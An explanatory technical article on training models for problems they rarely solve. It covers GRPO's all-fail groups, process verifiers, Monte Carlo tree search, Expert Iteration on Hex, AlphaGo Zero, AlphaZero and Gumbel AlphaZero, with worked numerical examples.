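# Tree search and expert iteration for training on problems a model rarely solves

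## Why a model that almost never succeeds is hard to train, and what search adds

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a problem and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works when at least some attempts succeed, but if the model solves a problem only once in a billion tries, it has almost no successes to learn from. Tree search, an older technique best known from chess and Go programs, builds a solution step by step, comparing alternatives and concentrating on the promising ones. It can therefore find solutions that the model would hardly ever produce in one go. Expert iteration combines the two methods. The current model guides a search, training on the results makes the model stronger, and the stronger model can then guide the next search to solutions that the previous one missed.

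Researchers have used this loop for board games, formal proofs and algorithm discovery. Its use for language models that reason in ordinary text is less settled. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds only a few systems that put tree search inside the reinforcement learning loop, and considers the question largely open.

### A proof as a sequence of moves

Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, illustrates Lean with a tiny theorem, which states that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" for any statements P and Q.

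At each step, Lean displays a state, which lists the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. A tactic is a command that changes the state. The tactic `intro P Q h` moves the assumption "P and Q" into the list of available facts under the name h, which leaves the goal "Q and P". A second tactic, `simp [h]`, simplifies that goal using h and closes it. Together, the tactics build a proof term, a single object that encodes the whole argument. Lean's kernel then accepts or rejects the term. According to Lean's language reference, the kernel is a small program that only checks proof terms, so a tactic can be arbitrarily complex without anyone having to trust it. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, and according to Lean's documentation, a passed check is meaningful only if it does.

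In reinforcement learning terms, the tactics are the actions. The policy is the model's probability distribution over next actions in a given state. Using the raw policy means sampling one tactic after another from that distribution, without search. The verifier decides whether a finished attempt is correct. Here it is the kernel, but it could also be the rules of a game, tests for a program, or an answer key for a school problem. A value function is a learned estimate of how well an attempt will go from an unfinished state. In AlphaProof, it predicts how many more tactics the proof needs.

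Pass@k, a common measure of success in this field, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k independent attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

### Where the training signal goes missing

A policy-gradient method samples some attempts, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that each attempt becomes more likely in proportion to its score. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the update is the average over all attempts of

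rᵢ · ∇ log π(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the i-th attempt, π(zᵢ) is the probability that the model gave it, ∇ log π(zᵢ) is the change of parameters that would make it more likely, and rᵢ is 1 if the verifier accepts the attempt and 0 if not. When every attempt fails, every term is zero and the model stays as it was.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that REINFORCE estimates ∇p, the gradient of the success probability p. Since ∇p equals p · ∇ log p, the average update shrinks along with p, and sampling more attempts doesn't change that. The paper proposes dividing the summed update by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts, which gives rare successes much more weight. If no attempt succeeds, the update is still zero.

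Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training language models on checkable answers, samples a group of attempts at the same problem. It gives each attempt an advantage, Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄, where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the group's average reward. Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, it gets an advantage of +15/16 and the others get −1/16 each. If all 16 fail, they all get zero.

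If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) puts this at about 18.5% when p = 0.1 and only 0.33% when p = 0.3. The same formula gives 98.4% when p = 0.001. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems with the lowest success rates the dead zone. Plain GRPO solved only about 35% of that paper's hard problems at pass@16.

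Dead groups are common even on easy problems. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school arithmetic, with groups of four attempts per problem. In one logged run, 54.75% of the groups contained only failures and another 14.5% only successes, so more than two thirds gave no learning signal.

Their fix gives every correct attempt +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. Accuracy after training rose from 28.4% to 73.8%. Doubling the group size to eight also recovered most of the loss, with accuracy reaching 81.7% for the group-average version and 85.8% with the fix. So all-fail groups can carry some signal, but it only lowers the probability of the failed attempts, and its average push towards success is again proportional to ∇p. For a problem with p = 10⁻¹⁰, that push is tiny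 compared with the noise from whichever failures the model happened to sample. The gains of Nie and colleagues fit this reading. Pass@1 rose by 11.9 points and pass@100 by only 2.2, so training mostly made it easier to find solutions that the model could already produce.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried rewarding intermediate steps on a deliberately simple task. A small language model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint, with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded at the start, and its success rate stayed at zero under all four training methods they ran. One of these, VinePPO, scores a step by how much it changes the success rate of fresh continuations sampled before and after it. When all the continuations fail, the step's score is zero.

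Prakash and Buvanesh also took the step scores from stronger models that solved 65% and 85% of the same graphs. This gave 50 to 60% of steps a non-zero score, but training still failed, and the outputs often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the model being trained. Training worked when they mixed in easier graphs with five branches of five nodes. Graphs with only two branches, or with branches only two nodes long, didn't help because the model learned shortcuts that worked only on those graphs. The difficulty of getting useful step scores matters for tree search too, because it also needs a source for its judgements about unfinished attempts.

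### Ten steps at one in ten

Suppose a proof needs ten tactics in a row, and the policy picks the right one with probability 0.1 at each step. A complete attempt then succeeds with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If GRPO sampled attempts in groups of 16, about one group in 625 million would contain a success.

With a perfect judge of single steps, the sampler can redraw each step until the judge accepts it. A right step turns up after ten draws on average, so the whole proof takes about 100 draws. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove the same kind of advantage for a string of D coin-flip choices with one correct outcome. Sampling whole strings takes 2ᴰ · D calls to the model on average, while sampling step by step takes 2D.

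People use a process verifier to judge whether a partial solution can still lead to a correct one. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) observe in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that computing the true value of a partial solution is typically intractable, so in practice people train an approximation, which makes mistakes.

If the judge accepts every correct step but also 10% of the incorrect ones, a draw passes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and only 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, of the accepted steps are correct. The probability that all ten accepted steps in a chain are correct is 0.526¹⁰, or roughly one in 610. Each chain takes 10/0.19, or about 53 draws, so a fully correct chain takes about 32,000 draws on average. That is hundreds of times more than with a perfect judge, but millions of times fewer than with no judge.

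The calculation assumes that the sampler never undoes an accepted step. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under this restriction, small errors in a judge can compound over a long solution. They also prove that an algorithm that sometimes erases steps can avoid this deterioration for a broad class of errors. One of their examples is a judge whose verdicts arrive one step late. Such a judge can't help choose the current step, but its verdict shows whether the previous step was a mistake. In the ten-step proof, a sampler that draws one follow-up step before deciding whether to keep the previous one would need at most about 200 draws.

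Distillation trains the policy to reproduce what the search found, so that it needs less search next time. If this raises the probability of the right step from 0.1 to 0.3, the raw success rate grows by a factor of 3¹⁰, about 59,000, because the improvement applies at all ten steps. The table gives the expected number of step draws for one correct proof, counting ten draws for every complete attempt.

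| How the sampler works | Right step with probability 0.1 | Right step with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attempts, checked only at the end | 100 billion | 1.7 million |
| Judge that passes 10% of bad steps, no going back | 32,000 | 220 |
| Perfect judge | 100 | 33 |

A better policy also makes a mediocre judge seem more accurate, because fewer of the steps it evaluates are wrong. When 30% of the proposed steps are right, about 81% of the accepted steps are right, and one chain in eight has no wrong steps.

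In real problems, steps differ in difficulty, several proofs may exist, and training on one problem may not make the model more likely to solve another.

### What a tree can exploit

Branching alone doesn't make a solution easier to find. If each of the ten steps has ten equally likely options and feedback comes only at the end, the full tree has ten billion leaves, and searching it amounts to sampling. Search is more efficient only when it can use some structure in the problem.

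Search gains the most from judging partial attempts, as the example shows. Lean does a little of this judging itself, because it rejects tactics that do not apply in the current state. But it accepts tactics that are valid and useless, so the value function has to distinguish them from useful ones.

Tree search also repeats work when different paths lead to the same state. In chess, different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, and an ordinary tree stores and searches that position separately each time. Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, merged these duplicates so that search results from one path could be used on the others. This reduced memory use by 30 to 70%, depending on the position. AlphaProof also merges tactics that lead to the same Lean state.

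Some problems also split into parts that can be solved separately. To prove "Q and P", for example, one can prove Q and P separately. Theorem provers record this in an AND–OR tree, where some nodes are solved when any one child is solved and others only when all their children are. If the ten-step proof splits into two independent five-step halves, and Lean can confirm each half alone, raw sampling needs about 100,000 attempts per half instead of ten billion for the whole proof.

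Finally, search can redirect compute away from attempts that have already gone wrong. In the example, 90% of independent attempts fail at the first step, but independent sampling still generates the other nine steps of each. Search can also divide compute unevenly across problems. Hubert and colleagues raise the search budget for a problem as recent attempts at it fail, up to a cap.

### Monte Carlo tree search

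Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the most common way of deciding where the effort goes. The root of its tree is the starting state, each edge is an action, and each node is the state that the action leads to. The tree grows by repeated simulations, each of them one pass from the root to a new leaf and back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides a simulation into four phases:

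1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the algorithm follows the most promising action at each node until it leaves the part of the tree built so far.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the new state to the tree, and the policy gives each available action a prior, its probability before the search has examined it.
3. **Evaluation.** The value function estimates how good the new state is.
4. **Backup.** The estimate travels back up the path, and every action along it updates its visit count and its average value.

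The classic algorithm had no value function. Its third phase instead played random moves to the end and used the final score, according to the review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021). This works tolerably in games because every game ends with a result. But random tactics almost never produce a proof, so random play would recreate the all-fail problem inside the search.

Selection has to balance actions that have done well against actions that the search has hardly tried. The usual rule, PUCT, picks the action a in state s with the highest

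Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average value that simulations have brought back after taking a in s.
- P(s, a) is the prior.
- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken a in s, and N(s) is the total over all actions there.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. Some implementations let it grow slowly with the number of visits.

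If c = 1 and a state has 16 visits, a tactic with a prior of 0.8, 15 visits and an average value of 0.3 scores 0.3 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.5. Another tactic with a prior of 0.1, one visit and a value of 0.4 scores 0.4 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.6. The search tries the second tactic next, although the raw policy would choose the first one eight times as often.

The prior also limits what the search can find. If an untried action starts with a value of zero and a prior of 0.001, and the other actions keep scoring 0.5, PUCT will not try it until the node has had about 250,000 visits. The limit is stricter in Lean, where nobody can list every possible tactic, so AlphaProof considers only those its policy samples. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) notes that the averages in the tree are useful only if simulations pass through the same nodes many times, which a very large number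 of options per state prevents.

When the simulations run out, the visit counts at the root form a new policy. An action that took 60 of 100 visits gets a probability of 0.6, even if its prior was 0.1. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) found that these probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own, and therefore describes MCTS as a policy improvement operator, a procedure that turns a policy into a better one. Distillation trains the network towards the new probabilities. The search improves decisions only in the states it visits. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) describes training as generalising those improvements to other states.

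A policy can learn from visit counts even when the attempt as a whole failed, though the counts can be no better than the value estimates behind them. AlphaProof, by contrast, trains only on steps from proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted and discards failed searches, so its search must succeed occasionally for the policy to learn anything.

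## Hex, Go and chess: Expert Iteration and AlphaZero

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named the loop of search and distillation Expert Iteration. The method builds on imitation learning, in which an apprentice, usually a neural network, learns to copy an expert's decisions. In ordinary imitation learning the expert never changes, so the apprentice has little left to learn once it plays about as well as the expert. In Expert Iteration the expert is a tree search guided by the apprentice, so improving the apprentice also improves the expert.

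Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. The current apprentice plays games against itself without search, and the algorithm collects positions from those games.
2. The expert runs a search from each position and labels it with the moves the search preferred.
3. A new apprentice trains to reproduce the labels.
4. The new apprentice guides the search in the next round.

The trained network suggests a move much faster than a search does, so Expert Iteration spends most of its running time running searches to produce labels. The searches are independent, so they can run on many machines at once.

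How fast the apprentice improves depends on the gap in strength between it and the search it guides, and on how much of that gap imitation closes. The gap caps what the next apprentice can gain by imitation. If the search is 400 rating points stronger and the next apprentice makes up half of that, the round gains 200 points. A bigger search widens the gap but produces fewer labels per hour, so the strongest possible expert isn't always the best choice.

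### The Hex experiments

Anthony and colleagues tested the algorithm on Hex, using a 9×9 board of hexagonal cells. Two players take turns placing stones. One tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, the other tries to connect the left edge to the right, and only one can succeed.

The first expert was a plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move. It had no neural network and judged positions by random play. After this search had labelled 100,000 positions, the researchers compared two training targets. The simpler target is the move a* that the search chose, with the loss

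−log π(a*|s)

The alternative is the share of visits that each move received, with the loss

−Σₐ (n(s, a) / n(s)) · log π(a|s)

Here n(s, a) is the number of visits to move a, and n(s) is the total, 10,000. If one move gets 5,100 visits and another gets 4,700, the chosen-move target gives the second move a probability of 0, the same as a blunder, while the visit target gives it 0.47.

The two networks predicted the search's first choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the one trained on chosen moves and 47.7% for the one trained on visits. But the network trained on visits had an Elo rating 50 ± 13 points higher, a lead that means winning about 57% of games. Anthony and colleagues attribute the gain to the visit target's lighter penalty for a wrong choice between two moves of similar strength, which means training puts more weight on the decisions that matter. The visit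 target also helps the next search, which needs a sensible prior for every move, including those that the previous search rejected.

Three more batches of 100,000 labels, on positions from the network's own games, added another 120 Elo. The network then matched the search it had been trained to imitate, winning 87 of 162 games against it without looking at any future positions.

The researchers then used the network to guide the search by adding a bonus for moves to which the network assigned high probability. Guided search beat plain MCTS in 97% of games with the same number of simulations. Running the network halved the search speed, but this slowdown mattered little in comparison, since doubling the simulations of the plain search produced a win rate of only 56%. These win rates correspond to gains of about 600 Elo points from the guidance and about 40 from the doubling.

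Anthony and colleagues also compared Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, starting both from the same network and giving neither a value function. Over five runs, with time measured in network evaluations, Expert Iteration learned stronger policies faster. It improved in every round and varied little between runs. Retraining after every 24,300 new labels, on the latest 243,000, worked better than collecting 243,000 new labels before each retraining.

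REINFORCE had plenty of wins to learn from in these games, so the comparison doesn't test whether Expert Iteration helps when successes are rare. Expert Iteration more likely did better because search gives each position its own training target, whereas REINFORCE gives every move in a won game the same credit.

For the final player, the researchers added a value function and collected about 7.4 million more labels. Late in training, the apprentice without search comfortably beat the experts from earlier in the run. The researchers tested the final player against MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009, with the help of a hand-written theorem prover that rules out inferior moves. At 10,000 simulations each, Expert Iteration won 75.3% of games. It still won 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000 simulations, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds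 per move, which made MoHex over six times slower. A stronger successor, MoHex 2.0, was not available for the match.

*Policy Gradient Search*, a later paper with the same lead author, includes measurements of the gap between expert and apprentice. Anthony and colleagues took networks from three points of one training run on 9×9 Hex and gave each an MCTS with 800 simulations per move. Search led the raw network by 481 Elo near the start of the run, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end, so the network had less to learn from the same search as it improved. The first and last of these leads correspond to win rates of about 94% and 73%.

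Their results also show how small differences between experts accumulate. Policy Gradient Search adjusts the network's policy during the search instead of building a tree. With the same network, it was on average about 65 Elo stronger than a simpler search that keeps the policy fixed. The researchers then trained one agent with each method as its expert. The agent trained with Policy Gradient Search beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273, while the agent trained with the simpler search lost by 540 to 108. Measured against MoHex, the two agents were about 335 Elo apart. Using MCTS as the expert produced stronger networks than either method.

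### AlphaGo Zero: one network, two targets

Silver and colleagues independently developed the same algorithm for Go and used it to train AlphaGo Zero. Anthony and colleagues estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training the Hex player.

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs, a probability pₐ for each move and a value v, which predicts the result for the player to move. In training, the program plays both sides and runs 1,600 simulations before every move. Search therefore chooses the moves in these games, whereas the Hex algorithm took its positions from games between raw apprentices. Each position in a finished game has two targets:

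- π is the policy target, the share of visits that each move received in the search from that position.
- z is the value target, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value to predict the winner, and the second trains the policy to match the search. The third, weighted by a small constant c, penalizes large parameters to reduce overfitting.

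Suppose the search gave three moves 60%, 30% and 10% of its visits, while the network had given them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The policy term is then about 1.66. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.90 if the network's probabilities matched the shares of visits. If the network had valued the position at 0.2 and the player to move won, the value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Putting the policy and value outputs in one network slightly reduced the accuracy of move prediction, but it improved the value estimates and raised playing strength by about 600 Elo.

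Value targets are much scarcer than policy targets, since a game of 200 moves yields 200 searches but only one result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that this can slow value function training and, in turn, policy improvement. With very few simulations, training on visit counts can even make the policy worse. A later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, addresses this problem.

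AlphaGo Zero trained on every position of every game, while the Hex algorithm kept only one position per game because positions from the same game resemble each other. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020) observe in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration* that keeping all positions also gives long games more influence. They tried three ways of changing the mix of training data, including one that gave each game equal weight. The changes made a large difference early in training in some of the fourteen board games they tested, but only a minor one on average.

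A loop that trains on its own searches can reinforce its blind spots, because the network learns to ignore any move that the search never tried. AlphaGo Zero counters this by mixing random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%. For the first 30 moves of each game, it also picks moves in proportion to their visit counts instead of always taking the most visited one. A new network replaces the one that generates the games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against it.

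In the first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. If the games averaged 200 moves, it ran about 1.6 trillion simulations. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

Silver and colleagues also trained the same network architecture on games between human experts. This network predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Human games gave a better start, but they were a fixed dataset, while the self-play games AlphaGo Zero trained on got better as it improved.

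### AlphaZero: the same loop for chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) generalised the program to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and called it AlphaZero. The loss stayed the same, but z could now also be 0, for a draw. AlphaZero did not use the symmetry of the Go board, which AlphaGo Zero had used to get eight training examples from each position. It also dropped the 55% test and always generated games with the latest network. Each search in training used 800 simulations.

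For chess, training took nine hours and 44 million games. It was this quick because AlphaZero generated games on 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips for running neural networks. Training the network used only 64 newer TPUs. As in Hex, most of the computation went into producing labels.

The 2018 journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), reports larger matches. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Its network let it beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, about 60,000 per second compared with 60 million.

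### How much of the search the network absorbs

If distillation were perfect, the raw policy would play as well as the search that trained it. Silver and colleagues measured how well each played for AlphaGo Zero after a second, 40-day training run. For chess, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open program that builds on AlphaZero's method.

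| Program | Search budget per move | Raw policy (Elo) | With search (Elo) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 5 seconds | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

In both games, the network alone plays much worse than the search, even after millions of training games. AlphaZero's raw policy solved 56.1% of a set of chess puzzles, and searching with 400 simulations per move raised this to 95.6%. The Elo gaps in the two games are not directly comparable, because the search budgets differ and frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess.

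AlphaGo Zero's raw network was still a strong player without search. It was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that beat the European champion using search on 176 graphics processors. The network alone could now do much of what had once required a large search, and adding search raised the rating by another 2,130 points.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) also found that AlphaZero played considerably worse without search. It suggests this is because training only requires the network to be good enough for a search of many simulations to reach strong moves, and doesn't require it to play well alone.

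Search may also be hard to compress into a single pass through a network. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations, using about 15 billion examples. Without search, the largest network reached 2,299 Elo in their tournament, more than 500 points above AlphaZero's raw policy. The network was about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training data.

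Further training can partly replace search during play. For AlphaZero players in Hex, Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found a simple trade-off between the compute used for training and the compute used for search at play time. This initially surprised Jones because search had seemed to need much less compute than training. Jones suggests that this is because search needs to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. Playing strength in Hex rises with the logarithm of training compute, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute again. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for Connect Four and Pentago.

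### Why self-play avoids the rare-success problem

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and no human examples, but it did not have the problem of a model that always fails. Every game of Go ends with a score, and one side wins even if both play badly. The first games therefore contain as many wins as losses, and the value function can start learning from them which positions tend to win.

A player who faces an equal opponent wins about half of decisive games. The chance of losing 16 such games in a row is 0.5¹⁶, or about one in 65,000. Draws weaken the signal in chess, but a drawn game still corrects the value function wherever it predicted a win or a loss.

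The balance lasts because the opponent improves along with the learner. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) explains that a learner wins whatever it does against a much weaker opponent and loses whatever it does against a much stronger one, so it can't find out which changes would help. GRPO likewise gets no signal when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Self-play avoids both situations without anyone having to choose suitable opponents, so it serves as an automatic curriculum.

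*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) tested this idea in a card game, without tree search. A player that trained against its own current policy won 43.5% of games against Smart, a fixed rule-based strategy, while a player that trained against earlier versions of itself won 40.6%. Training against the current policy also worked better than training against Smart, even though Smart was the opponent in the test. The paper suggests this is because a fixed opponent keeps leading the game into the same kinds of situation. The difference between training against current and earlier versions is small, so an exact match in strength may matter less than having opponents that improve at all.

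Self-play rewards are relative, since a win shows only that one side played better than the other. Training can therefore start from random play, and the standard rises as the player improves. A proof checker's standard is absolute and stays the same throughout training. The same is true of puzzles such as the Rubik's Cube, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ configurations, of which only the solved one gives a reward. McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, point out that a learner starting from random configurations might never solve the cube, and so never receive a learning signal.

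*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS with neural networks outside games, distinguishes two functions of self-play. The opponent's moves give the learner new positions to solve, and the opponent's strength determines what counts as success. In a single-player problem, the learner can replace only the second function, by competing with its own past results.

Laterre and colleagues used MCTS and a neural network for bin packing, where the task is to fit a set of items into as small a box as possible. Their program received a reward of +1 when a packing scored above the 75th percentile of its 250 most recent results and −1 when it scored below, so the target rose as the program improved. The program learned faster and found better packings with this ranked reward than with the plain score.

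The method of Laterre and colleagues depends on graded scores, which packing problems provide because even poor packings can be ranked against each other. A proof attempt only passes or fails the checker. If every attempt failed, every score would equal the threshold, and their tie rule would give the program +1 or −1 at random. The method also works best when all problems are about equally hard, since otherwise a good attempt at a hard problem can rank below a poor attempt at an easy one. Mathematical statements vary enormously in difficulty. A theorem prover therefore needs some statements that it can only just prove, much as Prakash and Buvanesh's model needed smaller star graphs before it could learn the larger ones.

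## Gumbel AlphaZero: when a small search makes the policy worse

AlphaZero spent most of its training computation on search, so using fewer simulations per move would greatly reduce the total. But a search that is too small can select worse moves than the policy that guided it, and distillation then trains the policy to copy them. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) redesigned AlphaZero's search to prevent this, and the new version learns with as few as two simulations per move.

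### What counts as an improvement

Let q(a) be the value of action a, meaning the expected result of taking a now and following the current policy π afterwards. In a given state, π is worth the average of these values, weighted by its own probabilities. A new policy π′ is an improvement if

Σₐ π′(a) q(a) ≥ Σₐ π(a) q(a)

If this holds in every state, π′ does at least as well as π overall. With exact values for every action, improvement would be trivial, since the new policy could always take the best one. But a search only estimates the values of the actions it visits, and a position on a full-size Go board can have up to 362 actions.

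### Visit counts as a compromise

AlphaZero trains its policy on visit counts, which are not values. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out how the two are related. The share of visits that each action receives approximates the policy y that maximises

Σₐ q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(π, y)

The first term is the value of y. The second is a penalty, or regularization, for moving away from the prior π. KL(π, y) is the sum of π(a) · log(π(a)/y(a)) over all actions. It is zero when y equals π, and it grows without limit as y withdraws all probability from an action that π considers possible. The weight of the penalty is

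λ = c · √N / (k + N)

where N is the number of simulations, k is the number of actions, and c is the exploration constant from PUCT. At each step, PUCT picks the action for which an extra visit would increase the objective fastest.

Once N is much larger than k, the penalty's weight λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred times as many simulations reduce it to a tenth. The policy therefore stays close to the prior after a short search and depends mostly on the search's value estimates after a long one.

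Suppose a state has three moves, A, B and C, with priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B lose (value 0), and C wins (value 1). If c = 1.25 and the search has the right value for every move, the optimal compromise gives C a probability of 0.77 at 10 simulations, 0.91 at 100 and 0.97 at 1,000.

Visit counts only approximate this compromise. Grill and colleagues prove that if the values stay fixed during the search, each action's share of visits, computed after adding one visit to every action's count, is within (k − 1)/(k + N) of the optimum, where k is the number of actions and N is the number of simulations. For 362 actions, this bound is 0.31 at 800 simulations. At 16 simulations it is 0.96, which is almost no constraint because shares lie between 0 and 1.

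The Gumbel AlphaZero paper gives three reasons why visit counts make poor training targets when simulations are few. If the search finds a good action late, that action may need many more visits before the counts reflect its value. Counts are also coarse, since five simulations can only express probabilities in steps of 0.2. And an action that the search never visits gets a target probability of zero, however good it is.

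To test this, Grill and colleagues computed the optimal compromise directly from the search's values and used it in place of the visit counts. They added this to MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment instead of being given the rules. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, their version learned faster and scored much higher than standard MuZero at 5 simulations per step. Their scores were comparable from about 24 simulations upward. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from using the compromise as the training target, while the remaining gain at 50 came mainly from using it to choose actions during the search.

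The same view has also led to new search rules. In *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Weichart (2025) notes that PUCT seems to have come from experiment rather than derivation. Weichart started with rules that have no prior, rewrote them as optimization problems, and added the prior to those problems. The resulting rules, which also account for how much an action's results vary, matched or beat PUCT on several benchmarks without extra computation.

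### Two simulations, three moves

Computing the optimal compromise still requires a value for C, and a small search may never visit C. In the three-move example, AlphaZero's search initially treats all values as 0. As long as it finds only losing moves, its choices depend only on the exploration bonus, which is proportional to a move's prior divided by one plus its number of visits.

1. The bonuses start in the ratio 0.5 : 0.3 : 0.2, so the search visits A and finds a value of 0.
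2. The visit halves A's bonus to 0.25, so the search visits B, which also has a value of 0.

If the search stops here, the visit counts give A and B probabilities of 0.5 each and C a probability of 0. Using these probabilities as the training target lowers the policy's expected value from 0.2 under the prior to 0. Training on it would teach the policy to avoid the only winning move, and the lower prior for C would make the next search less likely to try it.

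A third simulation would return to A, and only the fourth would reach C. The target would then be worth 0.25, slightly more than the prior.

Now suppose the search draws two different moves at random according to the priors, evaluates both and keeps the better one. It draws C first with probability 0.2, A and then C with probability 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.2, and B and then C with probability 0.3 × 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.086. It therefore finds C about 49% of the time, which gives an expected value of about 0.49 for the same two evaluations. If it could draw the same move twice, the expected value would be only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

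### Sampling with Gumbel noise

Danihelka and colleagues draw the actions with the Gumbel-Top-k trick. For each action a, it draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the action's prior probability. The action with the highest sum is then an exact random draw from the prior, and the k actions with the highest sums are k draws without repetition.

This is how one draw could turn out in the example:

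| Move | Log prior | Gumbel noise | Sum | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.69 | 0.40 | −0.29 | 0 |
| B | −1.20 | −0.30 | −1.50 | not visited |
| C | −1.61 | 1.10 | −0.51 | 1 |

The two highest sums belong to A and C, so the search visits these. It then selects the visited action with the highest

g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is any function that increases with the value. In the board-game experiments, σ multiplies the value by 50 plus the number of visits to the most visited action, which makes 51 here. C therefore scores −0.51 + 51 and easily beats A.

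The proof of improvement requires the same noise in both steps. Without the value term, the rule would select the action with the highest sum. That action is A in this case and, in general, a random draw from the raw policy. Adding σ(q(a)) can change the selection only to an action whose value is at least as high. The selected action is therefore never worse than the one the raw policy would have drawn with the same noise, and averaging over the noise gives the policy improvement inequality.

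This guarantee holds only if the values are right. If the value function rated C far below A and B, the search would discard C every time it sampled C, and the result would be worth almost 0. The guarantee also sets no minimum improvement.

With more simulations than sampled actions, the search can evaluate each action several times. PUCT is designed to give good actions as many simulations as possible. But at the root only the final choice matters, so Danihelka and colleagues use Sequential Halving, a method for finding the best of several options with a fixed number of trials. For 16 sampled actions, it divides 200 simulations into four phases of about 50. All 16 actions get about three visits each, then the best eight get about six more each, the best four get about twelve more each, and the last two get about 25 more each.

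### A target for unvisited actions

The policy could simply learn to predict the selected action, and Danihelka and colleagues consider this sufficient for many applications. But the search has also estimated values for the other visited actions. To use them, they complete the list of values by giving every unvisited action the value of the current policy, v. The new target probability of each action is proportional to

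π(a) · exp(σ(completed q(a)))

An action that turned out better than v gains probability relative to the unvisited ones, and an action that turned out worse loses it.

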